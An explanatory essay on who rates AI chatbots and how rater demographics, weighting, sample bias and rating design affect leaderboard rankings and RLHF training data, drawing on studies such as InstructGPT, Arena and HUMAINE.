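# Demographic Balance and Measurement Invariance in Human Ratings of AI Models

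## How people rate AI models and who the raters are

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to judge what the chatbots write, for example by reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Researchers call these judgements preference ratings, and the people who give them raters. Thousands or millions of these ratings together determine which model ranks first in a public ranking. They also shape how new models behave, because developers train on them. But people differ by age, country, schooling and much else, and no rater pool (all the people whose ratings enter a study or a training set) includes everybody. Researchers therefore ask whether a pool needs demographic balance, and whether people in different groups use the same rating form in the same way, a property that psychologists call measurement invariance.

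Ranking is the more visible use of the ratings. The best-known ranking is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where anyone can ask two unnamed models a question and vote on the answers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses it.

The standard way to train a language model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for an early model, InstructGPT. Paid labellers first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers tuned the model on those. Labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a labeller would prefer. Finally,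 the researchers adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. No human has to read the individual answers at that stage, so the preferences of a few dozen people, as far as the reward model has captured them, influence the answer to every prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result follows the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

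The two uses overlap. LMArena tells its visitors that their votes have changed how labs train models and which ones they release. Users of ordinary chat products also supply ratings. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two responses, a choice that is presumably used to train a later reward model. Developers have also used AI models to do some of the rating. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), human raters judged only helpfulness, and an AI model judged harm.

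### Rating formats

The most common format is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two responses side by side and chooses between them. Developers differ in how they handle raters who have no preference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface at Anthropic on which raters chose A or B and marked how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded every comparison marked at the weakest strength and counted the rest as wins of equal weight, so their data contain no ties. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Arena's voting form lets visitors choose either model, a tie, or an option for when neither answer is good. The platform chooses the two models and hides their names until the visitor votes.

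Raters can also rank more than two responses at once. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, though all of them come from one person in one sitting. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to record ties, then dropped the ties before training the reward model.

Raters can judge a single response by scoring it on a scale. The same OpenAI labellers scored each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, had three hired evaluators score texts from 1 to 5 for how well each text matched a position the researchers had written beforehand. This leaves less room for the evaluators' own taste, though the researchers still expected opinions to vary. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment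 Dataset*, had raters use a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which the raters never saw.

Scores carry more information than choices, because scores can be converted into a ranking but not the reverse. However, raters may use the scale differently, so one person's 70 may be another person's 85. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, because even a rater who scores everything low has to choose the better of two answers, but it does not establish what that rater means by "better".

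### From comparisons to a ranking

A leaderboard needs one number for each model, and raters supply only wins and losses between pairs. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every model a rating and ties the gap between two ratings to the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Here *a* and *b* are the ratings of models A and B, and the 400 is a convention from chess. Equal ratings give a chance of one half. Software searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary.

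Suppose raters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of about 70 points, so A is 70 points above B, and B is 70 above C. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula gives a gap of 141 points between them (the unrounded sum), which implies that A would win 69% of the time. A site with hundreds of models can therefore rank them all without matching every pair many times. The basic formula does not cover ties. Analysts count a tie as half a win for each side, leave it out, or use an extended model, as Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) do in their HUMAINE study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*.

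The gaps at the top of a real leaderboard are far smaller than in this example. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the first week of September 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Arena's overall board with 1507 ± 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 ± 4. A two-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%. Qwen3.8-Max was in 22nd place with 1480 points, and by the formula the leader should beat it about 54% of the time. If four in every hundred votes between those two models changed sides, they would be level. When a study reports that some group of raters moves a model by several ranks, the difference in preferences may therefore be small.

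LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, gives a 95% interval for each model's rating. The interval accounts for random variation in which votes were collected, but not for how the rating might change if a different group of people voted.

Reward models use the same mathematics, but score each response instead of each model. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Neither version has a term for the person who voted. If A wins 60 of 100 votes, its rating is the same whether all 100 voters lean slightly towards A or 60 always choose it and 40 never do. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores predicted its raters' choices well, and concluded that other people would agree at a predictable rate "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

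### Who the raters have been

The early training sets came from small groups of paid workers. For its 2022 data, Anthropic recruited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and others through the freelance site Upwork. It surveyed 115 general workers, who worked irregularly and mostly tried to provoke harmful answers, and 28 "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, of whom 19 answered a voluntary survey. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that all the raters of Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), lived in the United Kingdom and had English as their first language.

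| Rater pool | Women | White | Under 35 | 55 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general workers (115) | 52% | 82% | 25% | 16% |
| Anthropic, select workers (28) | 46% | 68% | 46% | 0% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT labellers (19) | 44% | 32% | 74% | 5% |
| DeepMind, Sparrow raters | 54% | 81% | 48% | 12% |

Gender is fairly balanced across rater pools, but few other characteristics are. Over half of the OpenAI respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis outnumbered Americans. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. By contrast, the 21 labellers who answered the survey in an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American. The raters of early AI models therefore varied in background, even between two projects at the same company.

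Headcounts also overstate the diversity of the data. At an early stage of the Anthropic project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the comparisons. The 115 general workers are the larger and older group in the table, but the select group, which had no respondents over 54, probably had more influence on what the model learned to treat as helpful.

Anthropic's researchers picked their select workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. OpenAI's researchers chose labellers partly for agreeing with their own judgements, with a soft cutoff at 75%. They also wanted people sensitive to the preferences of different groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for. Raters chosen for agreeing with the researchers will look more unanimous than the public,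 whatever their mix of ages and ethnicities.

These models are long obsolete, but developers have published less about their raters since. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what labs disclose, found mainly a statement for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that Anthropic works with outside platforms, which engage and manage the workers.

Public leaderboards have many more raters, but less is known about them. Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 and gathered over 3 million votes within two years, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Its raters are self-selected and may vote as often as they like. Arena's *FAQ* describes them as a global community of "AI enthusiasts and students", researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no figures. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, defended the votes on the ground that they agree well with those of expert raters. This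 agreement is good evidence that visitors do not vote at random, but it doesn't show whether people who don't use the site would vote the same way. Petrova and colleagues count self-selection among the basic flaws of such sites. They work for Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies, so they have a commercial interest in this criticism, but it seems right.

The alternative is to recruit raters from a panel. Firms such as Prolific and the pollster YouGov keep registers of people willing to answer questions for pay. The registers include details such as age, gender and country, so researchers can ask for the mix of people they want.

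### Balanced, representative and convenience samples

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach. Arena's visitors are a convenience sample, as were most of the early labelling teams. Researchers who want a particular mix of raters can use a balanced sample, which has a set number of people from each group, often equal numbers, or a representative sample, which has groups in the same proportions as a stated population.

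In a country where 80% of adults belong to group X and 20% to group Y, a representative sample of 1,000 raters has 800 from X and 200 from Y, and its unweighted average estimates the national average. A balanced sample has 500 from each group. It estimates group Y's average more precisely, but its unweighted overall average counts Y at two and a half times its real share. Researchers can correct this with post-stratification, which weights each rating from X by 1.6 and each rating from Y by 0.4 to restore the 80/20 split.

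Studies of AI preferences use both representative and balanced samples, sometimes within one project. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using representative samples recruited by YouGov. They then built a separate training set of 233,319 comparisons with raters balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM has representative samples for the UK and the US and balanced ones elsewhere, while HUMAINE recruited balanced groups and weighted the results to the census.

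A "representative" sample is representative only on certain traits. YouGov matched its samples to each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. People who sign up to answer surveys for money may still differ from other people in patience, curiosity or time spent online, and age quotas don't correct for those differences.

### Two separate questions

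To test whether their reward models would predict the choices of other raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had been trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop offers some reassurance that other raters would have given similar results, but all the labellers had come through the same hiring process.

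Early projects left largely open whether ratings from different groups mean the same thing. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic's researchers "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". If younger raters take "helpful" to mean quick and older raters take it to mean thorough, the combined helpfulness votes mix judgments of two different qualities.

Having too few raters from one group and having groups that use the rating scale differently are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose diners in a workplace canteen score the soup from 1 to 5 on cards, and office staff give it 4.5 on average while drivers give it 3.5. The drivers may like the soup less. If so, the overall score depends on how many drivers fill in a card, and the soup will seem better than it is on a day when most of them are on the road. But the drivers may like the soup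 just as much and give a 5 only to the best soup of their lives, while office staff give a 5 whenever they have no complaints. In that case, even a perfectly balanced set of cards mixes two scales, and if the cook collects more cards from drivers, the score falls but the cook learns nothing about the soup. The cook can see who answered by counting the cards from each group, but needs other evidence to find out what a 5 means, such as how often each group comes back for a second bowl.

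## When the make-up of a rater pool changes a result

A model's win rate in a rater pool is an average of its win rates in the groups that make up the pool, with each group counting by its share. Its win rate in the whole population is the same average with different shares. Subtracting the population figure from the pool figure gives the error that an unbalanced pool introduces:

error = Σ (*s* − *p*) × *w*

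For each group, *s* is its share of the pool, *p* is its share of the population, and *w* is the model's win rate among its members. The Σ means that the products are added up over all groups. If the pool has the same shares as the population, every bracket is zero and so is the error. The error is also zero if all groups have the same win rate, because any extra share for one group comes out of the shares of the others. With three or more groups, the products can also cancel by chance. With two groups, the error is the difference between one group's pool and population shares, multiplied by the gap between the two win rates.

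Suppose half of a population is younger and half is older, and people choose between model X and a rival. If 54% of younger people and 44% of older people choose X, it loses in the population with 49%. But in a rater pool that is 80% younger and 20% older, X wins with 52%. This 3-point error is the 30-percentage-point excess of younger raters multiplied by the 10-point gap between the two groups' support for X. X wins whenever younger raters make up more than 60% of the pool.

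A change of three percentage points in win rate is small, but it can affect a model's rank because leaderboard scores are close together. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 49% win rate puts X about 7 rating points behind its rival, and 52% puts it about 14 points ahead. Only 27 points separated the first and 22nd models on Arena's overall board in September 2026, so a model that gained 21 points against every opponent could climb many places. If X had won 70% of younger raters' votes and 60% of older raters' votes, it would have beaten its rival with any mix of the two groups.

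### How a trait can explain 1% of votes and still change the winner

Researchers often measure a trait's importance by variance explained, the share of the differences between ratings that the trait accounts for. In the example, age explains 1%. If a vote for X counts as 1 and a vote against it as 0, the variance of the votes is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25, because 49% of the population's votes are for X. Replacing each vote with the average for the voter's age group, 0.54 or 0.44, leaves a variance of 0.05², or 0.0025, because both averages are 0.05 from the overall mean. This is 1% of the total variance. The other 99% comes from differences between people in the same age group.

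The conversion works for any two groups of equal size. If their win rates differ by *d*, each group lies *d*/2 from the mean, and the variance between groups is *d*²/4. Near a 50% win rate the total variance is about 1/4, so the share of variance explained is about *d*², and the gap is about the square root of that share. A trait that explains 0.1% of the variance implies a gap of about 3 percentage points, and one that explains 4% implies a gap of about 20. When the groups are unequal, the same share of variance implies a larger gap. If one group is a tenth of the population, 1% corresponds to about 17 points.

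Age barely helps predict one person's vote in this example. Guessing from the overall result alone means always guessing against X, which is right 51% of the time, and knowing each voter's age group raises that to 55%. But over thousands of votes, individual differences average out while the gap between the groups remains. Low variance explained is therefore weak evidence that the make-up of a pool is harmless, though it does limit the possible error. With two equal groups and 1% of the variance explained, even a pool drawn entirely from one group would be off by only 5 percentage points.

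### Weighting the votes afterwards, and what it costs

A company that knows its raters' ages can correct the 80 to 20 pool by post-stratification. It gives each younger rater's vote a weight of 0.625 (0.5/0.8) and each older rater's vote a weight of 2.5 (0.5/0.2). Each group then counts for half, and X is back at 49%.

The price is precision, because a fifth of the raters now determine half of the result. Survey researchers measure the loss with a formula that goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish:

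effective size = *n* / (1 + CV²)

Here *n* is the number of votes, and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The mean weight in the example is 1, so CV² equals the variance, which is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5², or 0.5625. Dividing *n* by 1 + 0.5625 gives 64% of *n*, so 1,000 weighted votes are as precise as 640 votes from a pool that needed no weights. The margin of error (half the width of a 95% interval) grows from about 3.2 points to about 4.

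Weighting is usually worth the added noise. It removes a 3-point error that more votes would not reduce, while the noise it adds shrinks with every vote. In the example, weighting makes the result more accurate, on average, once the pool has more than about 160 votes. Very lopsided pools lose much more of their effective size. A pool split 95 to 5 keeps only 19% of it when an analyst weights the pool to equal shares.

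Weighting can reduce the precision of real surveys by nearly as much. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, report that weighting inflated the variance of one US Census Bureau survey by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8, so about 75,000 responses were only as precise as about 16,000. Weighting also cannot make up for a group that is missing entirely, as people over 54 were among the "select" workers who answered Anthropic's early survey.

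### Why equal cells help small groups

A balanced sample, with equal groups or "cells", suits researchers who want to know what a small minority prefers. Its benefit and drawback both follow from Kish's formula. The figures below are margins of error in percentage points for a study with 1,000 raters and a win rate near 50%. The overall figures for equal cells account for weighting the groups back to their population shares.

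| Population | Recruitment | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | Proportional | 3.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 80% and 20% | Equal cells | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 95% and 5% | Proportional | 3.2 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| 95% and 5% | Equal cells | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

With proportional recruitment, a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies 50 raters, and the resulting margin of error of 14 points can hide almost any difference of interest. Recruiting the same number of raters from each group cuts that margin to 4.5 points. It also makes the overall estimate less precise, because the study spends more of its money on raters whose ratings get little weight in the total.

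Equal cells can produce the wrong winner if the ratings aren't weighted. If preferences are the same as before but 80% of the population is younger, X wins in the population with 52% but gets only 49% in an unweighted pool split equally between younger and older raters.

HUMAINE, a study by Petrova and colleagues, ran 22 demographic groups as separate tournaments with between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons each. It then fitted one statistical model to all the votes, which gives every AI model an overall skill and adds a small adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political group. The method pulls these adjustments towards zero unless the votes support a difference, which keeps a small group's ranking from following noise. For the leaderboard, HUMAINE averaged the adjustments, weighted by census shares. It did not stratify by gender or education, so the weights cannot correct an imbalance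 on either.

### What balance cannot repair

The weights in all these examples rest on the assumption that the older people in the pool vote like older people in general. Suppose that half of each age group are technology enthusiasts, who favour X by 12 points more than other people of their age. Enthusiasts are keener to rate chatbots, and they make up 80% of the raters in both age groups. The company recruits equal numbers of younger and older raters. X gets 57.6% of the younger votes and 47.6% of the older ones, so it wins with 52.6% overall instead of losing with 49%. The age quotas are met exactly and the gap between the age groups is still 10 points, so nothing in the data reveals the problem.

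Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that covers this kind of selection as well:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person is in the data and what that person would answer, *f* is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The formula is exact, and it is the pool-error formula with every person treated as a separate group. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero for every question. Quotas and weights can remove only the part of ρ that comes from the traits they cover.

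Even a very small ρ can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng considered the polls before the 2016 US presidential election and supposed that together they had reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey whose error was known after the vote, Meng estimated ρ for Trump supporters at about −0.005. At that value, supporters would be a tenth of a percentage point less likely than others to end up in the polls, and the 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The nominal margin of error would be 0.06 percentage points, but a margin that accounted for ρ would be about 5 points.

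The 80 to 20 pool has a similar limit. Its error of 3 points is as large as the typical random error in a sample of about 280 people, so without weights it can never be more accurate than about 280 randomly drawn votes. More votes narrow the interval but don't reduce the bias. Meng calculated that a nominal 95% interval contains the truth about half the time when the bias is twice the standard error, and practically never when it is five times the standard error. A bias of 3 points reaches those ratios at about 1,100 and 7,000 votes. With the same bias, a small study's wide interval is more likely to contain the truth than the narrow interval of a leaderboard with millions of votes.

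Bradley and colleagues tested the theory on three online surveys that asked American adults in spring 2021 whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. They compared the results with the known answer, the official count of first doses.

| Survey | Responses per wave | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 points |
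| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey lacked weights for education and race, which explains part of its error. The Census survey's weights matched the population on age, sex, race and education, but its estimate was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that politics and rural residence may have contributed. Party allegiance is correlated with both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys, and rural residence is correlated with vaccination and home internet access. Neither survey asked about party or used weights for rural residence.

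The small survey did better mainly because Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to those without internet. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its waves using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey, that wave overestimated uptake by 2 points, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 at the time.

Such biases affected some answers more than others here, which changed the rankings. In March 2021, the two big surveys' rankings of the states barely agreed with the official ranking, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26, though these rose above 0.7 by May.

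Small samples don't guarantee accuracy either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 vaccination surveys in Germany were significantly off the benchmark.

Some of the 17 points may come from how people answered rather than from selection. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, points out that Meng's framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias. Bradley and colleagues accept that their calculation covers every source of error, including question wording. Even so, matching a sample on a few traits does not make it representative on others.

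Researchers can check vaccine surveys against official vaccination counts, but nobody has an official count of which chatbot the public prefers. As Meng notes, a sample also contains no direct information about its own ρ. Researchers can compare pools recruited in different ways, but two pools that agree may share the same bias.

### When a convenience sample is good enough

However, there is also a body of evidence that convenience samples often give the right answer. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) examined 27 pairs of survey experiments. Each pair was an original study on a nationally representative American sample and a repeat with workers from Mechanical Turk, which also supplied some of Anthropic's early raters. The abstract reports 101,745 responses, but the paper's *Errata* puts the number of observations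 in the analyses at 69,599.

Earlier work had shown that the average effects in such pairs were close. Coppock and colleagues found that this mostly held within 16 subgroups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. In 393 comparisons of the same subgroup across the two samples, the effects differed significantly 59 times and were never both significant with opposite signs. This seems to be because the treatments worked about equally well on everyone. Within a typical study, the effects for all subgroups clustered around the average, so it hardly mattered who took part.

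The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The vaccine surveys estimated a level, the share of people who had been vaccinated, and people differed greatly in whether they had been. The experiments estimated a contrast between randomly assigned treatments. If Mechanical Turk workers are more liberal than the public, that shifts the answers in both arms of an experiment, and the shift cancels when one arm is subtracted from the other. The pool-error formula still applies, with each group's treatment effect in place of its win rate, and the error is close to zero when the effects are similar across groups.

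In a pairwise comparison of AI models, as in an experiment, a rater's general harshness or generosity cancels out, but differences in taste between raters do not. If one model gives the correct dose of a medicine and the other gives a wrong one, nearly everyone who can tell which is correct will make the same choice, so a convenience sample is probably enough. If the models differ in length, tone or political caution, there is less reason to expect agreement, and the result may depend on who votes.

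Even so, the experiments are only limited evidence against gaps large enough to matter on a leaderboard. A gap of 10 points between two groups' win rates is a fifth of a standard deviation. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that their subgroups were small and that larger samples would reveal more variation. They expect that variation to be modest, but a modest gap was enough to change the winner in the 80 to 20 pool. Their studies were all online experiments with American residents, so they provide no evidence about differences between countries.

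### Splitting a budget between items and raters

Besides recruiting more kinds of people, a team can choose how to spread its ratings across items (an item is a prompt with its responses, or a text to label). If it can afford 1,000 ratings, it can collect one rating for each of 1,000 items or ten ratings for each of 100 items.

For an overall win rate, spreading the ratings out is better. Call the number of ratings per item *K* and the total budget *B*, and suppose that each rating comes from a different person. Then the variance of the estimated win rate is

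(*K* × variance between items + variance between raters on the same item) / *B*

Raising *K* increases the first term and doesn't change the second. If the variance between items is 0.05 and the variance between raters is 0.20, a budget of 1,000 ratings gives a standard error of 1.6 points with one rating per item and 2.6 points with ten. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern in real ratings. Studies with one rating per document produced more stable rankings of systems than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

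One rating per item cannot show how far people disagree about an item. If the votes across all prompts are evenly divided, every prompt may divide people, or half the prompts may go clearly one way and half the other. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how the best split between more items and more ratings per item depends on the purpose of an evaluation. They built a simulator and fitted it to existing datasets in which several people had labelled the same texts. For each item, the simulator draws a set of probabilities for the possible labels. It draws human labels and model A's labels from those probabilities, and model B's labels from a version with added noise. Model A is therefore better by construction, and the researchers used the simulator to examine how many human labels it takes to detect this reliably.

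The best number of ratings per item depended mostly on the measure of success. When Pandita and colleagues scored the models on matching the majority label, one or two ratings per item were usually best. This approach took 1,000 ratings for a dataset of chatbot conversations labelled for safety. Only 500 were needed when they scored the models on matching the whole spread of human answers, with 80 people judging each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had also found that as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible at a fixed budget.

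Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the research, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often needed. This is true for evaluations that measure the range of opinion, but for those that measure the majority label, the paper's own results mostly support using the usual number of raters or even fewer.

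The extreme splits also call for caution, because 500 ratings at 80 per item cover only about six items. The simulator applies the same noise rule to model B on every item, whereas a real model may be good at recipes and poor at legal questions, and six conversations would be too few to reveal that. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of noise, and they could not afford to collect new ratings to check the results.

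A study of demographic differences needs more ratings per item than a leaderboard does. If ten raters per item are split evenly among five groups, each group has only two people on each item. Researchers can still compare the groups' averages over many items, but they can't identify the particular items on which the groups disagree.

The number of different raters matters too, and the total number of ratings doesn't show it. If 20 people supply 50 ratings each, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, the 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) extends the simulation approach to account for each rater's habits, and finds that differences between models are then harder to establish and require larger budgets. In the early Anthropic data, most of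 which came from about 20 workers, adding another worker would probably have helped more than collecting another batch of ratings from the same people.

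## Studies in which people rate live conversations

Some researchers let people talk with AI models about whatever they like and then ask which model did better. This resembles ordinary use, and it can show how preferences differ between groups if the researchers also record who the raters are. Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE to do this, recruiting 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific to compare 28 models. Their quotas covered 22 groups: three age bands in each country (18–34, 35–54, and 55 or over), four ethnic groups in each country, supporters of five British parties, and American Democrats, Republicans and independents.

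Each participant picked a topic and typed messages into a single box, which sent them to two unnamed models at once. Participants had to exchange at least three messages with the models, and the median was six. Because both models received the same messages, neither got an easier conversation, but participants could not follow up on just one model's answer, as they could in normal use. Most conversations (71.5%) were requests for information, and health was the most common subject.

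Participants then answered five questions by choosing "model A", "tie" or "model B". Four covered particular qualities: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth asked for an overall winner. The 119,890 answers amount to about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per participant. The paper's counts for the 22 groups add up to about twice as many, perhaps because every comparison involves two conversations.

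### How HUMAINE turns votes into ranks

HUMAINE's participants called the overall contest a tie about 10% of the time. Petrova and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, in which a tie has its own probability:

P(A wins) = e^η / *Z*

P(tie) = ν / *Z*

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. η is model A's advantage over model B with a particular rater, and ν measures how readily people call a tie on a given question. For two equally good models, η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties, and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%, the tie rate on trust, ethics and safety.

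The rater's background enters through η:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (*u*_A − *u*_B) / √3

Here θ is a model's baseline skill, and *u* is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps this sum on the same scale as a single adjustment.

Suppose model A's baseline is 0.10 above model B's, and ν is 0.22. A rater whose groups favour neither model chooses A 49.5% of the time, calls a tie 10% of the time and chooses B 40.5% of the time. If the adjustments for people over 55 favour B by 0.20, then η falls to about −0.02 for an older rater, who chooses A 44.3% of the time and B 45.7% of the time. This small adjustment makes B the more likely choice.

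HUMAINE learns a separate scale for each of its age, ethnic and political adjustments, and each scale grows if the groups it covers disagree consistently. It adds these adjustments together, with no extra term for combinations such as being over 55 and a Labour supporter.

### Differences by age, politics and ethnicity

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and a DeepSeek model ranked second. Mistral's Magistral Medium and two Grok models from xAI followed, with closely overlapping intervals. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

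Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by averaging the absolute difference between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older group. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank improved with the age of the raters, and it ranked first among older people in both countries.

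Older participants also chose "tie" more often. The tie rate on the overall question rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest, a difference that chance would rarely produce with several thousand comparisons per age band. The rise was larger for task performance, from 32% to 39%, while the rate for communication style was between 17% and 20% in every age group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell models apart on usefulness. But older people may also notice the same differences and be more willing to press "tie", and the tie rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

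The team used tie rates to check whether group effects simply add up. For every pair of traits they predicted each combination's tie rate from the two traits separately, and then measured what the prediction missed. These misses, or interactions, accounted for the following shares of the variation between combinations:

| Traits combined | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Age and politics | 7% | 35% |
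| Age and ethnicity | 41% | 29% |
| Politics and ethnicity | 41% | 50% |

Petrova and colleagues interpret the larger interactions as patterns unique to particular combinations of groups, but sampling noise may explain most of them. The largest American interaction was only 2 percentage points. The smallest American combination had 170 observations, and in a sample of that size, chance typically moves an 11% tie rate by 2.4 points. The largest British interaction was 8.5 points, but some British combinations had very few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK. The team acknowledges that small samples may have inflated the British estimates. The check also covers only how often people call ties, so it doesn't show whether combinations of traits affect which model people prefer.

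### Testing the age effect

Chance could explain some or all of the 2.8-place shift, because models change places between any two samples of voters, even if the samples don't differ in age or anything else. Dividing the participants at random into groups as large as the age groups would show how far ranks shift by chance, but Petrova and colleagues report no such comparison.

A rough calculation suggests that the random shifts could be sizeable. If HUMAINE's 24,000 comparisons were spread evenly over three age bands in two countries, each group would have about 4,000. Each model would take part in about 285 of these, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the models' true win rates were spread evenly from 35% to 65%, adjacent models in the ranking would be 1.1 points apart, and a typical error would move a mid-ranked model by about two places. HUMAINE's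 method shrinks noisy adjustments towards zero, so its random shifts are probably smaller, but it's unclear by how much.

Individual ranks can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing three votes from one arena, 0.005% of the total, replaced one of its top five models. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing votes at random would change the ranking less. Still, among older raters, Magistral Medium fell below models whose overall scores were very close to its own.

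The best evidence for a real age effect is that the age shifts are about twice as large as those for ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues used the same method for all three traits, and most of the ethnic and political groups have less data than an age band. If the shifts were mostly noise, there would be little reason to expect larger ones for age.

The order of the other two traits, ethnicity and politics, is less certain. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a launch report on 27 of the models and 21,352 comparisons, also put age first, but found more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political groups. The later paper, with one more model and about 12% more comparisons, reverses that order. Because the two analyses share most of their data, their agreement about age is not an independent replication. The launch report also describes the group differences as "not large enough to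 fundamentally alter the top-level rankings", a more modest conclusion than the paper's.

Age therefore probably does affect preferences more than ethnicity or politics in this sample, but the 2.8 places include an unknown amount of noise.

### What the 1% figure measures

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, published in June 2026, covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes that chose a clear winner. According to its summary, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. It also describes rank differences of three to four places between the US and the UK. The two findings are compatible, but the 1% is easy to misread because the report applies it to several outcomes.

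In the summary of Prolific's report, the 1% refers to how people judge, meaning what they give weight to and how readily they choose a winner. In the detailed results, it is the share of differences in engagement that demographics predict, with engagement measured by how much raters write in optional comments. In the later explanation of the gap between countries, it refers to predicting an individual's vote. The report states both the figure and the measure behind it only for comment length.

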